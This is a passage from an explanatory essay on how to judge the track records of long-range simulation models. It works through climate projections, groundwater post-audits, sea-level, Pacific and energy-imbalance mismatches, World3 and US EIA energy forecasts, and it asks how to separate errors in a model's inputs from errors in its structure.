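Both errors are root mean squares, and the benchmark is a forecast of no change in temperature. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast with the same error as the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores less than 0.

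If the forecast and the outcome are both straight lines from the same starting point, both errors grow in proportion to time. Time then cancels out, leaving

skill = 1 − |forecast trend − observed trend| ÷ |observed trend|

The economist Matthew Lilley gives this version in *Epstein Audit I* and points out that it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A forecast of twice the observed warming scores 0, as does a forecast of no warming, so the score can't show whether models exaggerate warming.

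The choice of benchmark can change whether a forecast's skill is positive or negative, where skill is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the benchmark's. Suppose the world warms by 0.20 °C a decade and a model predicted 0.25 °C. Against a benchmark of no change, the model's skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. But if the benchmark continues an earlier trend of 0.18 °C a decade, the skill is 1 − 0.05/0.02 = −1.5.

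A fair benchmark is a forecast that somebody could sensibly have used at the time. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending that trend would have given a poor forecast, and a forecast of no change was harder to beat. By 2001 the warming was well established, so beating a no-change forecast was not much of an achievement. Hausfather and colleagues use the no-change benchmark throughout, so a good score is more impressive for the older projections.

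A model based on good physics may still forecast no better than a simple benchmark. Suckling and Smith (2013) compared decade-long hindcasts from a set of climate models with those from a statistical method based on past observations, and found the models were not significantly more skilful.

### Natural variability and measurement error

Temperatures vary naturally from year to year, which can make a good forecast look bad over a short period. If these variations are independent and have a standard deviation s, the 95% margin of error on a trend over n years is roughly

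margin = 2s × √(12/n³) per year

With s = 0.1 °C, the margin is 0.22 °C a decade for a 10-year record and 0.04 °C a decade for a 30-year record. A 10-year record would therefore hardly distinguish a trend of 0.2 °C a decade from no trend. The true margins are wider because warm years tend to cluster. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because they had only ten years of observations to compare it with.

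The observations also have errors, so Hausfather and colleagues use five temperature records. They call a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two includes zero. A projection can pass this test because it is accurate or because the observations are too uncertain to show that it is wrong, so the result is best read alongside the skill score.

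### Wrong inputs or a wrong response?

The last step is to find out whether the inputs or the model's response caused the error. Suppose a model predicts warming of 0.3 °C a decade because its makers expect forcing to grow by 0.6 watts per square metre a decade. Forcing instead grows by 0.4, and the world warms by 0.2 °C. The predicted trend is 50% too high, but both the model and the world warmed by 0.5 °C for each extra watt per square metre, so the model's response was right and the inputs caused the error.

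Hausfather and colleagues express this ratio as an implied transient climate response (TCR):

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. The TCR is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising steadily for about 70 years. It is lower than the climate sensitivity because the oceans are still taking up heat at that point.

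Model Y, also invented, predicts the right warming from too little forcing.

| | Forcing growth per decade (W/m²) | Warming per decade (°C) | Implied TCR (°C) | Skill on trend | Skill on response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.85 | – | – |
| Model X | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Given the correct future forcing, model X would predict the right amount of warming and model Y would predict 60% too much, but anyone who looked only at temperatures would choose model Y.

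The correction also has weaknesses. Nobody measures total forcing directly, and the aerosol part is poorly known. If the real growth in forcing could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the observed TCR could be anything from 2.5 to 1.5 °C, and a model with a TCR anywhere in that range would pass. The method also assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which is reasonable while forcing grows steadily. But if forcing levels off, the planet keeps warming for a while as the oceans adjust, and the ratio of warming to forcing comes out too high.

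A fair score also depends on whether the forcing was an input to the model or calculated by it. Modellers can't be expected to predict economic growth, but if a model calculates its own aerosol effect from faulty equations, correcting for the forcing hides a structural error.

### Seventeen projections of global warming

Hausfather and colleagues looked at models published between 1970 and 2007. They scored the 17 projections from 1970 to 2001, leaving out the one from 2007. In eight of the 17, forcing grew significantly faster or slower than it did in reality. Most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

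Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on warming over time, four were too warm and three were too cool. Fourteen of the 17 were consistent on implied TCR. The average skill was 0.69 on both measures, so a typical projection missed the observed value by about 31%. The table shows nine of the projections and who made them.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Result | Skill on implied TCR | Result |
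| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | consistent | 0.51 | consistent |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | consistent | 0.41 | too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | too cool | 0.42 | too low |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | consistent | 0.83 | consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | too warm | 0.81 | consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | too warm | 0.79 | consistent |
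| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | too cool | 0.28 | too high |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | consistent | 0.86 | consistent |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | consistent | 0.76 | consistent |

Hansen's Scenario B predicted about 54% too much warming, but its forcing grew 27% too fast, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. The error in forcing therefore explains more than half of the excess warming, and the rest is within the range of uncertainty. In Scenario A, forcing grew 97% too fast, and the same calculation shows that the model produced nearly 20% too little warming per unit of forcing.

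A single model should give about the same TCR in every scenario, but this one didn't. Rapidly growing forcing lowers the implied TCR because the oceans lag further behind, and the nearly constant forcing in Scenario C after 2000 raises it. Gavin Schmidt, one of the co-authors, says in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction doesn't work well for Scenario C.

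The test did detect one structural error, in Rasool and Schneider's model, whose response was much too weak. According to Schmidt, this was mainly because the model left out how the stratosphere adjusts to extra carbon dioxide and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Schneider pointed out the problem in 1975, and his 1981 recalculation with Thompson has a skill of 0.82 on implied TCR.

Correcting for forcing didn't improve the average skill, although the number of projections that passed rose from 10 to 14. The correction raised the scores of eight projections, lowered those of another eight and left one unchanged. Some projections probably passed on implied TCR because the uncertainty about past forcing makes that test easier. Manabe's implied TCR was about 50% too high by its skill score, yet it counts as consistent. The 95% range for that score runs from −0.11 to 0.94, so we can't conclude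 much about the model from it.

Several projections from the 1970s also had errors that cancelled. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts immediately to extra carbon dioxide, ignoring the delay while the oceans warm, so their response was too strong. They also left out methane and the other greenhouse gases, so their forcing was too weak. Nic Lewis, a critic of climate models, estimates in a comment published with a 2020 post by the economist Ross McKitrick that total forcing has grown over 50% faster than carbon dioxide forcing alone since 1970. These models' good temperature forecasts are therefore weaker evidence for their equations than they appear.

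### The dispute over the response

In a post on the blog Climate Etc., McKitrick tries to explain why Hausfather and colleagues' result seems to conflict with a 2018 study by Lewis and Judith Curry. Their study used a much longer temperature record and estimated a transient climate response of about 1.3 °C, well below the CMIP5 models' average of about 1.8 °C. If models do respond too strongly, it is surprising that so many of them passed Hausfather and colleagues' test.

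Hausfather and colleagues calculated the ratio by fitting a straight line to temperature against forcing. McKitrick objects that temperatures scatter around a steady trend while forcing wanders without returning to one, so a line fitted to them can look far more precise than it is. He instead compared year-to-year changes in temperature with year-to-year changes in forcing. The models still didn't differ significantly from the observations, but the range for the observed TCR was now so wide that it included zero, negative values and Lewis and Curry's estimate. On this view, the conflict disappears because the records are too short to determine the TCR.

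This method discards information about slow, cumulative effects, a major drawback that McKitrick acknowledges. Changes from one year to the next come mostly from El Niño and similar fluctuations, while greenhouse warming builds up over decades. One reader commented under the post that the method treats temperature as a random walk, which makes no physical sense. Hausfather and colleagues had also given a physical reason to expect a straight line, which is that surface warming should be roughly proportional to forcing while forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean has barely warmed. McKitrick says that Hausfather promised to correct some mistakes in the paper's description of its statistics, though he doubted that any important result depended on them.

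Later work suggests that about 40 years of warming contains useful information about the TCR. *Transient Climate Response from observations 1979-2022* (2022) cites a finding by Tokarska and colleagues that the 1981–2017 warming trend correlates with the TCR at 0.82 across the CMIP6 models. This correlation helps to estimate the real TCR only if the same relationship holds in the real climate, and natural variability could still have added to the observed trend.

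McKitrick also objects to the simpler comparison of trends. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet near the start of the record, which made the later rise look steeper. After removing the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, McKitrick gets an observed trend of 0.15 °C a decade for 1988–2017, down from 0.20. Scenario B predicted 0.28, so its skill falls from 0.60 to 0.13. But the two observed trends do not differ significantly, and Scenario B included a volcanic eruption that McKitrick did not remove.

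McKitrick thinks Hausfather and colleagues' margins of error for the response are too narrow, while Lilley thinks their margins for the observations are far too wide, which lets most models pass. Either way, the pass counts are the weakest part of the study. The skill scores for warming over time are more reliable, and Lilley agrees that the models were consistently more accurate than a forecast of no warming, by a decent margin. McKitrick's conclusion that we learn nothing about climate models from the paper is therefore too strong, at least for global average temperature.

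### Auditing groundwater forecasts

Hydrologists can often separate inputs from response more cleanly, because pumping is easier to measure than the forcing from aerosols. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) went back to Anderson's model of two river basins in central Arizona. Anderson had calibrated it on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast changes in water levels between 1965 and 1974.

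Konikow compared the forecast with measurements from 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The predicted declines were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres). The forecast had assumed the wrong amount of pumping, which Konikow found could account for the average error.

The error in total pumping couldn't account for all of the error in water levels. The largest errors in water level did not occur where the errors in pumping were largest. The root mean square error across the wells was √(73² + 47²), or about 87 feet. If the right pumping total had reduced every error by 73 feet, a typical error of 47 feet would have remained. Konikow suggests structural causes: the model treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional, and it ignored the sinking of the land, which can squeeze extra water out of the ground.

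A wrong assumption about pumping can also make a poor model look good. In 1965 hydrologists forecast how far irrigation would lower the water table in Nebraska's Blue River basin by 1982. According to the US Geological Survey's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time*, the predicted and measured declines were similar in size. But farmers had pumped far more water than the forecast assumed. With the true amount of pumping, the model would have predicted a much larger decline than the one that occurred. Apparently, its value for the aquifer's storage was too low and it underestimated how much water would come from other sources, such as streams. Alley and Emery (1986) found this in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska* by checking the pumping as well as the water levels.

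A recent Danish audit had a better result. Engineers building a motorway through the town of Silkeborg, partly below the water table, needed to know how high the groundwater might rise by 2100. Hydrologists calibrated a model mainly on just over two years of measurements from 35 wells, where the water level typically varied by only 15 cm over the year. The builders then pumped out groundwater, lowering the level by 2 to 2.5 metres in places, which let the hydrologists test the model under conditions very different from those in the calibration data.

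The model used the measured volume of pumped water, so a wrong guess about pumping couldn't affect the result. Troldborg and Refsgaard (2019), in the project's final report, *Grundvandsmodel for motorvejsstrækning gennem Silkeborg*, show results for two wells and say the model reproduced the size of the declines in water level surprisingly accurately. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023), in *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, also found that the original model's prediction of the pumping volume needed to lower the water table was close.

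The comparison with Arizona isn't entirely fair, because Konikow scored a ten-year forecast that used guessed pumping, while the Danish team tested their own model over a few months with measured pumping. The Danish result is good evidence that the model responds correctly to a large disturbance, but weaker evidence for its forecast for 2100, which also depends on future rainfall.

Kidmose and colleagues found that the Danish model had underestimated the uncertainty of its predictions, which was its main fault. The excavations confirmed most of its geology, but small corrections to the layers at the foot of a slope made its simulations markedly more accurate. Near the underground walls beside the road, uncertainty about the geology alone gave the simulated water level a standard deviation of up to a metre, more than the uncertainty from climate change. The engineers later added a drain, and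 Troldborg and Refsgaard concede that it would have been useful to include the geological uncertainty in the original design.

The skill score defined above can't detect overconfidence, because it uses only the central forecast. One score that can is the logarithmic score:

score = −ln(probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

A lower score is better. Suppose two hydrologists both predict that the water level will fall by 2 metres, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 metres, and it falls by 2.3 metres. If both forecasts are normal distributions, the second gave the outcome about 15 times as much probability as the first, so its score is about 2.7 lower. If the level had fallen by exactly 2 metres, the first would have scored better, so hydrologists can't improve their scores just by claiming to be very uncertain.

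To make audits more useful, Kidmose and colleagues recommend four steps: test the original predictions on new data, estimate their uncertainty, revise how the model represents the system and recalibrate it, and estimate the uncertainty again. At Silkeborg, testing only the central predictions would not have revealed the overconfidence.

### What a few successes can show

Suppose that a model has made three independent forecasts and all three were good enough by a standard fixed beforehand. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of three successes in a row is (1 − p)³. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that gives this result a probability of 5%:

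(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

A model that fails 63% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting three forecasts out of three right. After such a record, 63% is therefore the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, not a best guess, since a model that never fails would have the same record. Ten successes out of ten lower the limit to 26%, and 59 out of 59 lower it to 5%.

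The 17 climate projections aren't independent tests, and even if they were, 14 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 40%. They all concern the same planet over overlapping periods between 1970 and 2017, a span too short for even two separate 30-year climate averages. Many also share assumptions. According to McKitrick, five of the projections from the 1970s used climate sensitivities of 2.3 or 2.4 °C, so a lucky choice of sensitivity would have helped all five. Konikow's 77 wells aren't independent tests either, because they all tested one model under one set of pumping assumptions.

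The calculation also assumes that future forecasts will be like past ones. The population model without a ceiling gave good one-year forecasts while the population was small. If it did as well for a thousand separate small populations, the formula would give a failure rate of at most 0.3%, but the model would fail every time once those populations neared their ceilings.

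## What do the records of long-range simulation models show?

Climate models have forecast global average temperature fairly well, but their results for winds, rain, sea ice and many other features are mixed. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed how well models reproduce observed trends in 27 features of the climate. They count ten as successes, including global temperature, the total water vapour in the air and the rising risk of marine heatwaves. In seven cases the models get the direction of the trend right but generally get its size wrong. Six are clear mismatches, and four are too uncertain to judge.

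These counts aren't a success rate, because the 27 features aren't a random sample. Simpson and colleagues point out that a mismatch is easier to publish than a match, and that anyone who compares enough variables, regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance. Some mismatches also disappear when the data improve. For example, earlier studies found that extreme winter cold was becoming more common in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models, but the apparent increase came from changes in which places had data.

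A model's match with observations can also be misleading. In the CMIP5 generation of climate models, only the runs with too much global warming lost as much Arctic sea ice as the real world did.

Most of these comparisons use hindcasts driven by estimates of real emissions, at least up to 2014, so wrong guesses about future emissions can't explain most of the mismatches, though errors in those estimates might.

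### Sea level since the 1990s

In August 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and three colleagues published an evaluation of sea-level projections that the IPCC made in the mid-1990s. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC expected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm.

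Sea level is a sum of several contributions:

rise = expansion of warming water + glaciers + ice sheets + changes in water stored on land

If the total was about 1 cm too low and the ice-sheet part was 2 cm too low, the other parts together must have been about 1 cm too high, offsetting roughly half of the ice-sheet error.

Wrong emissions assumptions can't explain this pattern on their own. Higher-than-expected emissions would also have warmed the water and melted the glaciers faster, so all three errors would tend to have the same sign. The ice-sheet error looks mainly structural. In the 1990s, scientists knew little about how warm seawater can destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below. Greenland's ice has also flowed into the ocean faster than scientists foresaw, according to Tulane University.

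The omission caused little error over 30 years, but it could cause a large error over a century or two. Melting all the glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica would raise sea level by less than half a metre, while melting the two ice sheets would raise it by tens of metres. An accurate projection of the total rise for 1995–2025 is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of a projection in which ice sheets supply most of the rise.

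Later projections have a similar record. In Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, the observed rise over 2007–2022 fell within the projections' 90% range across 96% of the ocean's area. The ranges were evidently not too narrow, but this test is easier than it sounds because neighbouring stretches of ocean tend to rise together and observations easily fall within a wide range.

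Here too, the projections were less accurate for the parts than for the total, and it isn't settled whether they ran too high or too low. Camargo found that they tended to overestimate the rise due to added water. But ice-sheet losses between 2007 and 2017 raised the sea by 12.3 mm, which matched the IPCC's most pessimistic projections, according to Imdieke's *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*. Both findings can be right, since added water also comes from glaciers and from the land, and the two studies cover different periods.

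### The Pacific and the Southern Ocean

The western tropical Pacific is warmer than the eastern part, where winds draw up cold water. In most climate models, greenhouse gases warm the east more than the west, which should have reduced the contrast by now. Instead, the contrast has grown since 1979. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 model runs and found only one in which the contrast grew as much as the average of an observational dataset. Only 20 runs reached even the bottom of that dataset's uncertainty range.

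The models also predicted that the Southern Ocean around Antarctica would warm and lose sea ice. Instead, its surface cooled slightly, and the ice expanded a little until 2015. The ice then shrank quickly, and *Compound drivers of Antarctic sea ice loss and Southern Ocean destratification* (2026) reports record lows in 2023. The models' sea ice predictions therefore look much worse in a comparison that stops in 2015 than in one that continues to the present.

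These regional errors affect the global average. Across the models, runs with more warming in the eastern Pacific also warm more globally. But the real world warmed more than this relationship implies, given how little the eastern Pacific warmed. If modellers corrected the Pacific and changed nothing else, their models would presumably warm too little overall, so the good global record may partly depend on the regional error.

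Natural variability is one possible explanation. The Pacific has natural swings that last decades, and a model could fail to reproduce the one sequence we have observed without being wrong. Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, tested this with 50 runs of a Japanese model, MIROC6, from different starting states. The observed contrast grew by 0.47 °C over 44 years, and practically none of the runs matched that. The model's main natural swing in the Pacific was about as large as the real one, so the model wasn't simply varying too little. Natural variability could still have contributed, but Pacific variability alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the mismatch.

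Wrong inputs may also matter, since researchers have proposed that the uneven spread of aerosols or the loss of Antarctic ozone helped to cool these regions. Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026), in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, also note that conventional models leave out fresh water from melting Antarctic ice, which can cool the sea surface. One could call this a missing input or a missing process, depending on whether one thinks a climate model should calculate its own ice sheets.

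The evidence that the models' structure is wrong comes from a simulation with a much finer grid. Most climate models use grids too coarse to represent ocean eddies, which are swirls of water often only tens of kilometres across, so they use an approximate formula for the heat that eddies carry. Kang and colleagues ran the ICON model with a grid of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the atmosphere, fine enough to calculate the eddies directly. For 1979–2014, it reproduced the cooling in both the Southern Ocean and the south-eastern tropical Pacific, and it simulated 0.56 °C of global warming, close to the observed figure.

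The proposed explanation begins with stronger winds over the Southern Ocean, which shift its main current northwards, so less heat crosses the current towards the pole. The surface cools, and winds carry the cooling towards Peru and Chile. There, cooler water favours low cloud, which reflects sunlight and cools the water further. In most models, this cloud response is too weak to pass the cooling on to the tropics. ICON's response is still 33% weaker than observed, but stronger than in most other models.

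This is promising, but it is a single run. To see whether chance could have produced the match, Kang and colleagues used a 110-year run with conditions fixed at 1950 levels. The cooling was barely inside the 95% range of trends from that run. They conclude natural variability alone is an unlikely explanation. But a result inside the range doesn't rule it out, and 110 years contain only three separate 36-year periods. Finer grids also haven't helped consistently in other models. Kang and colleagues suggest some of those grids were still too coarse for the eddies.

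Lin and Watanabe instead attribute the error to how the Pacific responds to the North Atlantic in the models. In the observations, the eastern Pacific tends to cool over the decades when the North Atlantic is warming. The models reproduce the timing of the Atlantic's changes but not the pattern of the Pacific's response. When Lin and Watanabe replaced the simulated pattern with the observed one, the models' average trend in the contrast rose from −0.05 to 0.29 °C over 44 years, more than halfway to the observed 0.47.

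Putting an observed pattern into a model is bound to bring the model closer to observations, so the improvement suggests where the error may lie but doesn't confirm a cause. The record since 1920 covers only about one full cycle of Atlantic variability. Structural error probably accounts for part of the mismatch, but nobody can yet say how much, or whether modellers should look first at eddies, clouds or the link with the Atlantic.

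### Earth's energy imbalance

The Earth's energy imbalance is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the energy it sends back to space. While the imbalance is positive, the planet gains heat. Satellite measurements show that the imbalance more than doubled in about two decades. Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues report in *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* that it reached 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023, about twice what climate models predicted.

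That comparison sets one exceptional year against a smooth prediction. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared the satellite record with 239 runs of 30 models and found that even the 2023 value was within the range of the runs. The trend is a bigger problem:

| Quantity | Models consistent with observations |
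| --- | --- |
| Average imbalance, 2001–2025 | 13 of 30 |
| Trend, 2001–2025 | 10 of 30 |
| Trend, 1985–2025 | 8 of 30 |

Some of the agreement on the average comes from errors that cancel over time. The imbalance in the models tends to be too large at the start of the period and too small at the end.

One suspected cause was a switch in the models' inputs. These runs use estimates of past forcing through 2014 and a scenario after that, which changes the assumed amount of volcanic particles. Bimpiri and colleagues found that the switch had disturbed only a few models.

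Fan, Paynter and colleagues (2026) tested the inputs more thoroughly in *Forcing dataset updates impact regional but not global Earth radiation budget trends*. They ran the atmosphere model AM4 five times with the old inputs and five times with a new set extending to 2021, which includes better estimates of China's falling air pollution. The table gives trends for 2001–2021 in watts per square metre per decade. A negative infrared trend means more energy is escaping.

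| | Satellites | AM4, old inputs | AM4, new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absorbed sunlight | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Infrared | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Net imbalance | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Better inputs didn't improve the simulated global trend. The wrong warming pattern in the Pacific can't explain the shortfall, because Fan and colleagues gave the model the observed sea temperatures. Nearly all of it is in absorbed sunlight, which suggests something is wrong with the model's clouds, aerosols or bright surfaces.

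The gap is uncertain, however. The 95% margins are 0.21 for the satellite trend and 0.22 for the model's. If the two errors are independent, the difference is

0.44 − 0.12 ± √(0.21² + 0.22²) = 0.32 ± 0.30

which only just excludes zero. The new inputs may also contain errors. For example, they gave the model a larger increase in particles over Siberia than satellites support.

In *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth's energy imbalance*, Park and Soden (2025) estimated from satellite data that aerosols' effect on clouds over most of the ocean had hardly changed the imbalance since 2003. Their estimate conflicts with a popular explanation for the extra sunlight, which is that cleaner air has made clouds less reflective. Governments had reduced pollution in East Asia and North America, but Australian wildfires and a volcanic eruption near Tonga had added particles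 in the south. Five models gave an average increase of 0.14 watts per square metre per decade from the same effect on clouds. If Park and Soden are right, part of the rise in those models comes from an effect that contributed almost nothing, and the models' other errors are larger than the total suggests.

Their estimate isn't conclusive, because it relies on indirect measures of aerosols and leaves out land and the polar regions. Seiji Yukimoto, whose team compared 15 models with observations, still suspects that the problem lies in how models represent clouds' response to aerosols, as Live Science reports in *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*.

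The sunlight and infrared parts of the energy imbalance may be more informative than the total. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found no clear relation across 37 models between climate sensitivity and the trend in the total imbalance. But in all the models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C, the trends in sunlight and infrared were both much too weak. These errors partly cancel in the total, because the extra sunlight adds heat and the extra infrared removes it.

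Models with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C can be reconciled with the sunlight trend only if they underestimate the recent aerosol forcing by at least 50%. If the aerosol effect was negligible, as Park and Soden think, these models would do even worse. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the least sensitive models have a wrong response. For the rest, it is unclear whether the main fault is in the clouds' response to warming, their response to aerosols, or the inputs.

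### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It simulates the world as a few connected totals: population, industrial capital, farmland and food, non-renewable resources, and long-lasting pollution. Industry uses its output to build more factories, which use up resources faster. As the remaining resources become harder to extract, extraction takes a growing share of capital, and eventually industry can't replace what wears out. Because farms depend on industry, food production then falls and death rates rise.

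In World3's "standard run", which continues past policies, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to a commentary on the website Resilience. Unlike a climate model, World3 needs almost no outside inputs, because it calculates births, investment and pollution itself. If the decline doesn't come, its defenders would have to blame the parameters, starting values or equations rather than a wrong emissions forecast.

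The physicist Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with several decades of data and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data and four scenarios, and the standard run was no longer among the two closest fits. Those were a scenario with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, which has a milder decline.

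It may seem impressive that a model from 1972 fits at all, and it does count against anyone who expected growth to stop by 2000. But the data say little about which future to expect. Suppose that in 1970 the world had enough of a resource for 250 years at that year's rate of use, and that use grows by 3% a year. Measured in years of 1970 use, the amount used after t years is

(e^(0.03t) − 1) / 0.03

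Suppose also that extraction costs stay the same until half the resource is gone. The table shows when half is gone for different stocks. In the last two rows, discoveries and substitutes make the total stock grow.

| Usable stock in 1970, at that year's rate of use | Half gone in |
| --- | --- |
| 250 years | 2022 |
| 500 years | 2041 |
| 250 years, growing by 2% a year | 2104 |
| 250 years, growing by 3% a year | never |

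Up to 2022, all four worlds would have the same costs and could have the same industrial output, food and population, so even a perfect match with the record couldn't favour one over another. World3's scenarios differ slightly even before they diverge sharply, so researchers can rank them. But the ranking depends on these small differences, and it changed between Turner's comparisons and Herrington's.

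In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to match data on world development. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry.

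The results from Nebel and colleagues show that the collapse doesn't depend on the exact parameter values of 1972. They don't test the equations, because every version they tried used the same ones. If those equations make growth run into a limit under most plausible settings, a better fit will mainly change when that happens.

Critics have objected to World3's equations from the start. The model combines all lasting pollution into one total and all non-renewable resources into one stock, so it can't represent a switch from a scarce metal to a common one. It has no prices, which in a real economy rise with scarcity and encourage people to economise, search for new deposits and invent substitutes. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex argued that the collapse depended on a few pessimistic assumptions, and that steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control could prevent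 it. The last two rows of the table show how much changing such assumptions can affect the result.

The modelers who built World3 could reply that it includes some of the effect of prices, since it shifts capital into extraction as resources run down. They could add that their critics also extrapolate, because nobody has shown that substitutes will keep appearing at 2 or 3% a year. Neither assumption can be checked against data from before resources become scarce. A lasting fall in world industrial output over the next decade or so would be evidence for World3, and continued growth would be evidence against it, provided that nobody postpones the predicted decline again.

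### Energy forecasts in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* and regularly compares them with what happened. Its main projection, the Reference case, comes from a large simulation of energy supply and demand. The forecasters give the model a path for oil prices and economic growth, and assume that current laws stay the same and temporary policies end on schedule.

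The errors vary greatly by quantity. In the table, the figure for energy intensity (energy used per dollar of economic output) comes from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*. The other figures come from EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review*, which covers editions up to 2011.

| Quantity | Average size of error | Projections that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imported crude oil price | 33.3% | 20.5% |
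| Natural gas price at the well | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| Energy intensity | 10.0% | 93.3% |
| Petroleum net imports | 9.9% | 63.7% |
| Crude oil production | 6.2% | 62.0% |
| Petroleum use | 5.2% | 63.7% |

A forecast can have a small percentage error even if the model has little skill. People replace cars and furnaces slowly, so petroleum use changes little from year to year, and a forecast of no change might also have been within a few per cent. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that total energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while the projections showed it growing. For those years, a forecast of no change would almost certainly have been more accurate than the model's.

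Errors usually grow with lead time. EIA lists them by edition for electricity generated from natural gas, and the figures for 2021 were:

| Edition | Error in the projection for 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | −29.1% |
| 2016 | −26.1% |
| 2017 | −23.7% |
| 2018 | −12.4% |
| 2019 | −0.7% |
| 2020 | +4.0% |
| 2021 | −9.3% |

The 2019 edition was more accurate than the 2021 edition, so a shorter lead time doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The editions from 2015 to 2017 all missed the rapid shift from coal to gas.

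EIA attributes much of that shift to shale gas. From about 2008, longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing lowered costs and raised output beyond what the modellers had assumed. In some years gas production exceeded even the projections from a scenario with unusually generous supplies. This was an input error if modellers treat technical progress as an assumption supplied from outside the model, but a structural error if they expect the equations to calculate how high prices encourage better drilling.

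Shale gas also reversed the direction of the price errors. About three-quarters of the gas price projections in the review of editions up to 2011 were too low, but in the 2010s prices were generally lower than projected. Raising the later projections to correct for the earlier errors would have made them worse.

The error in energy intensity has a clearer cause. The Reference case leaves out future laws by design, and new laws have generally made the country more energy efficient, so EIA expects the projected intensity to be too high. If we treat the projection as an estimate of what would happen without new laws, we can't attribute all of the excess to errors in the model's equations.

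The rules of the projection and the model both seem to have contributed to the error for wind and solar power. From the 2010s onwards, generation from both grew faster than the Reference case projected. EIA says this happened because Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that the projections had treated as ending, states required utilities to buy renewable power, and equipment became cheaper and more productive faster than expected. The 2025 review replaced tables of percentage errors with charts, so it shows the direction of the solar error but not its average size.

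Even a moderate error in a growth rate can cause a large error in the forecast for a small, fast-growing industry. If solar output grows by 30% a year and a model projects 10%, the forecast is 15% too low after one year, 57% too low after five and 81% too low after ten. Starting each new edition of the forecast from the latest actual output removes the accumulated error but leaves the growth rate wrong.

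EIA could estimate how much of the solar error came from policy by rerunning an old edition with the tax credits and state rules that actually applied. Any remaining shortfall would come from the model's cost assumptions or its equations. The rerun would not separate the causes completely, because subsidies increase sales and manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as they sell more. A model that omitted this learning would underestimate the effect of the policies even if they were entered correctly.

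Electricity prices stayed close to or slightly below the Reference case. EIA explains that cheap gas and cheaper renewables offset the expected increases in other costs. Someone who checked only the electricity price would have thought the model was working well, although it had overestimated coal use and gas prices and underestimated wind and solar power.

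## Do models that matched the past best also predict new conditions best?

If the models that best matched the past also best predicted new conditions, forecasters could rank models on an early part of the record and rely on the top-ranked ones afterwards. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested this on 17 climate models from CMIP3, the generation of models used in the IPCC's 2007 report.

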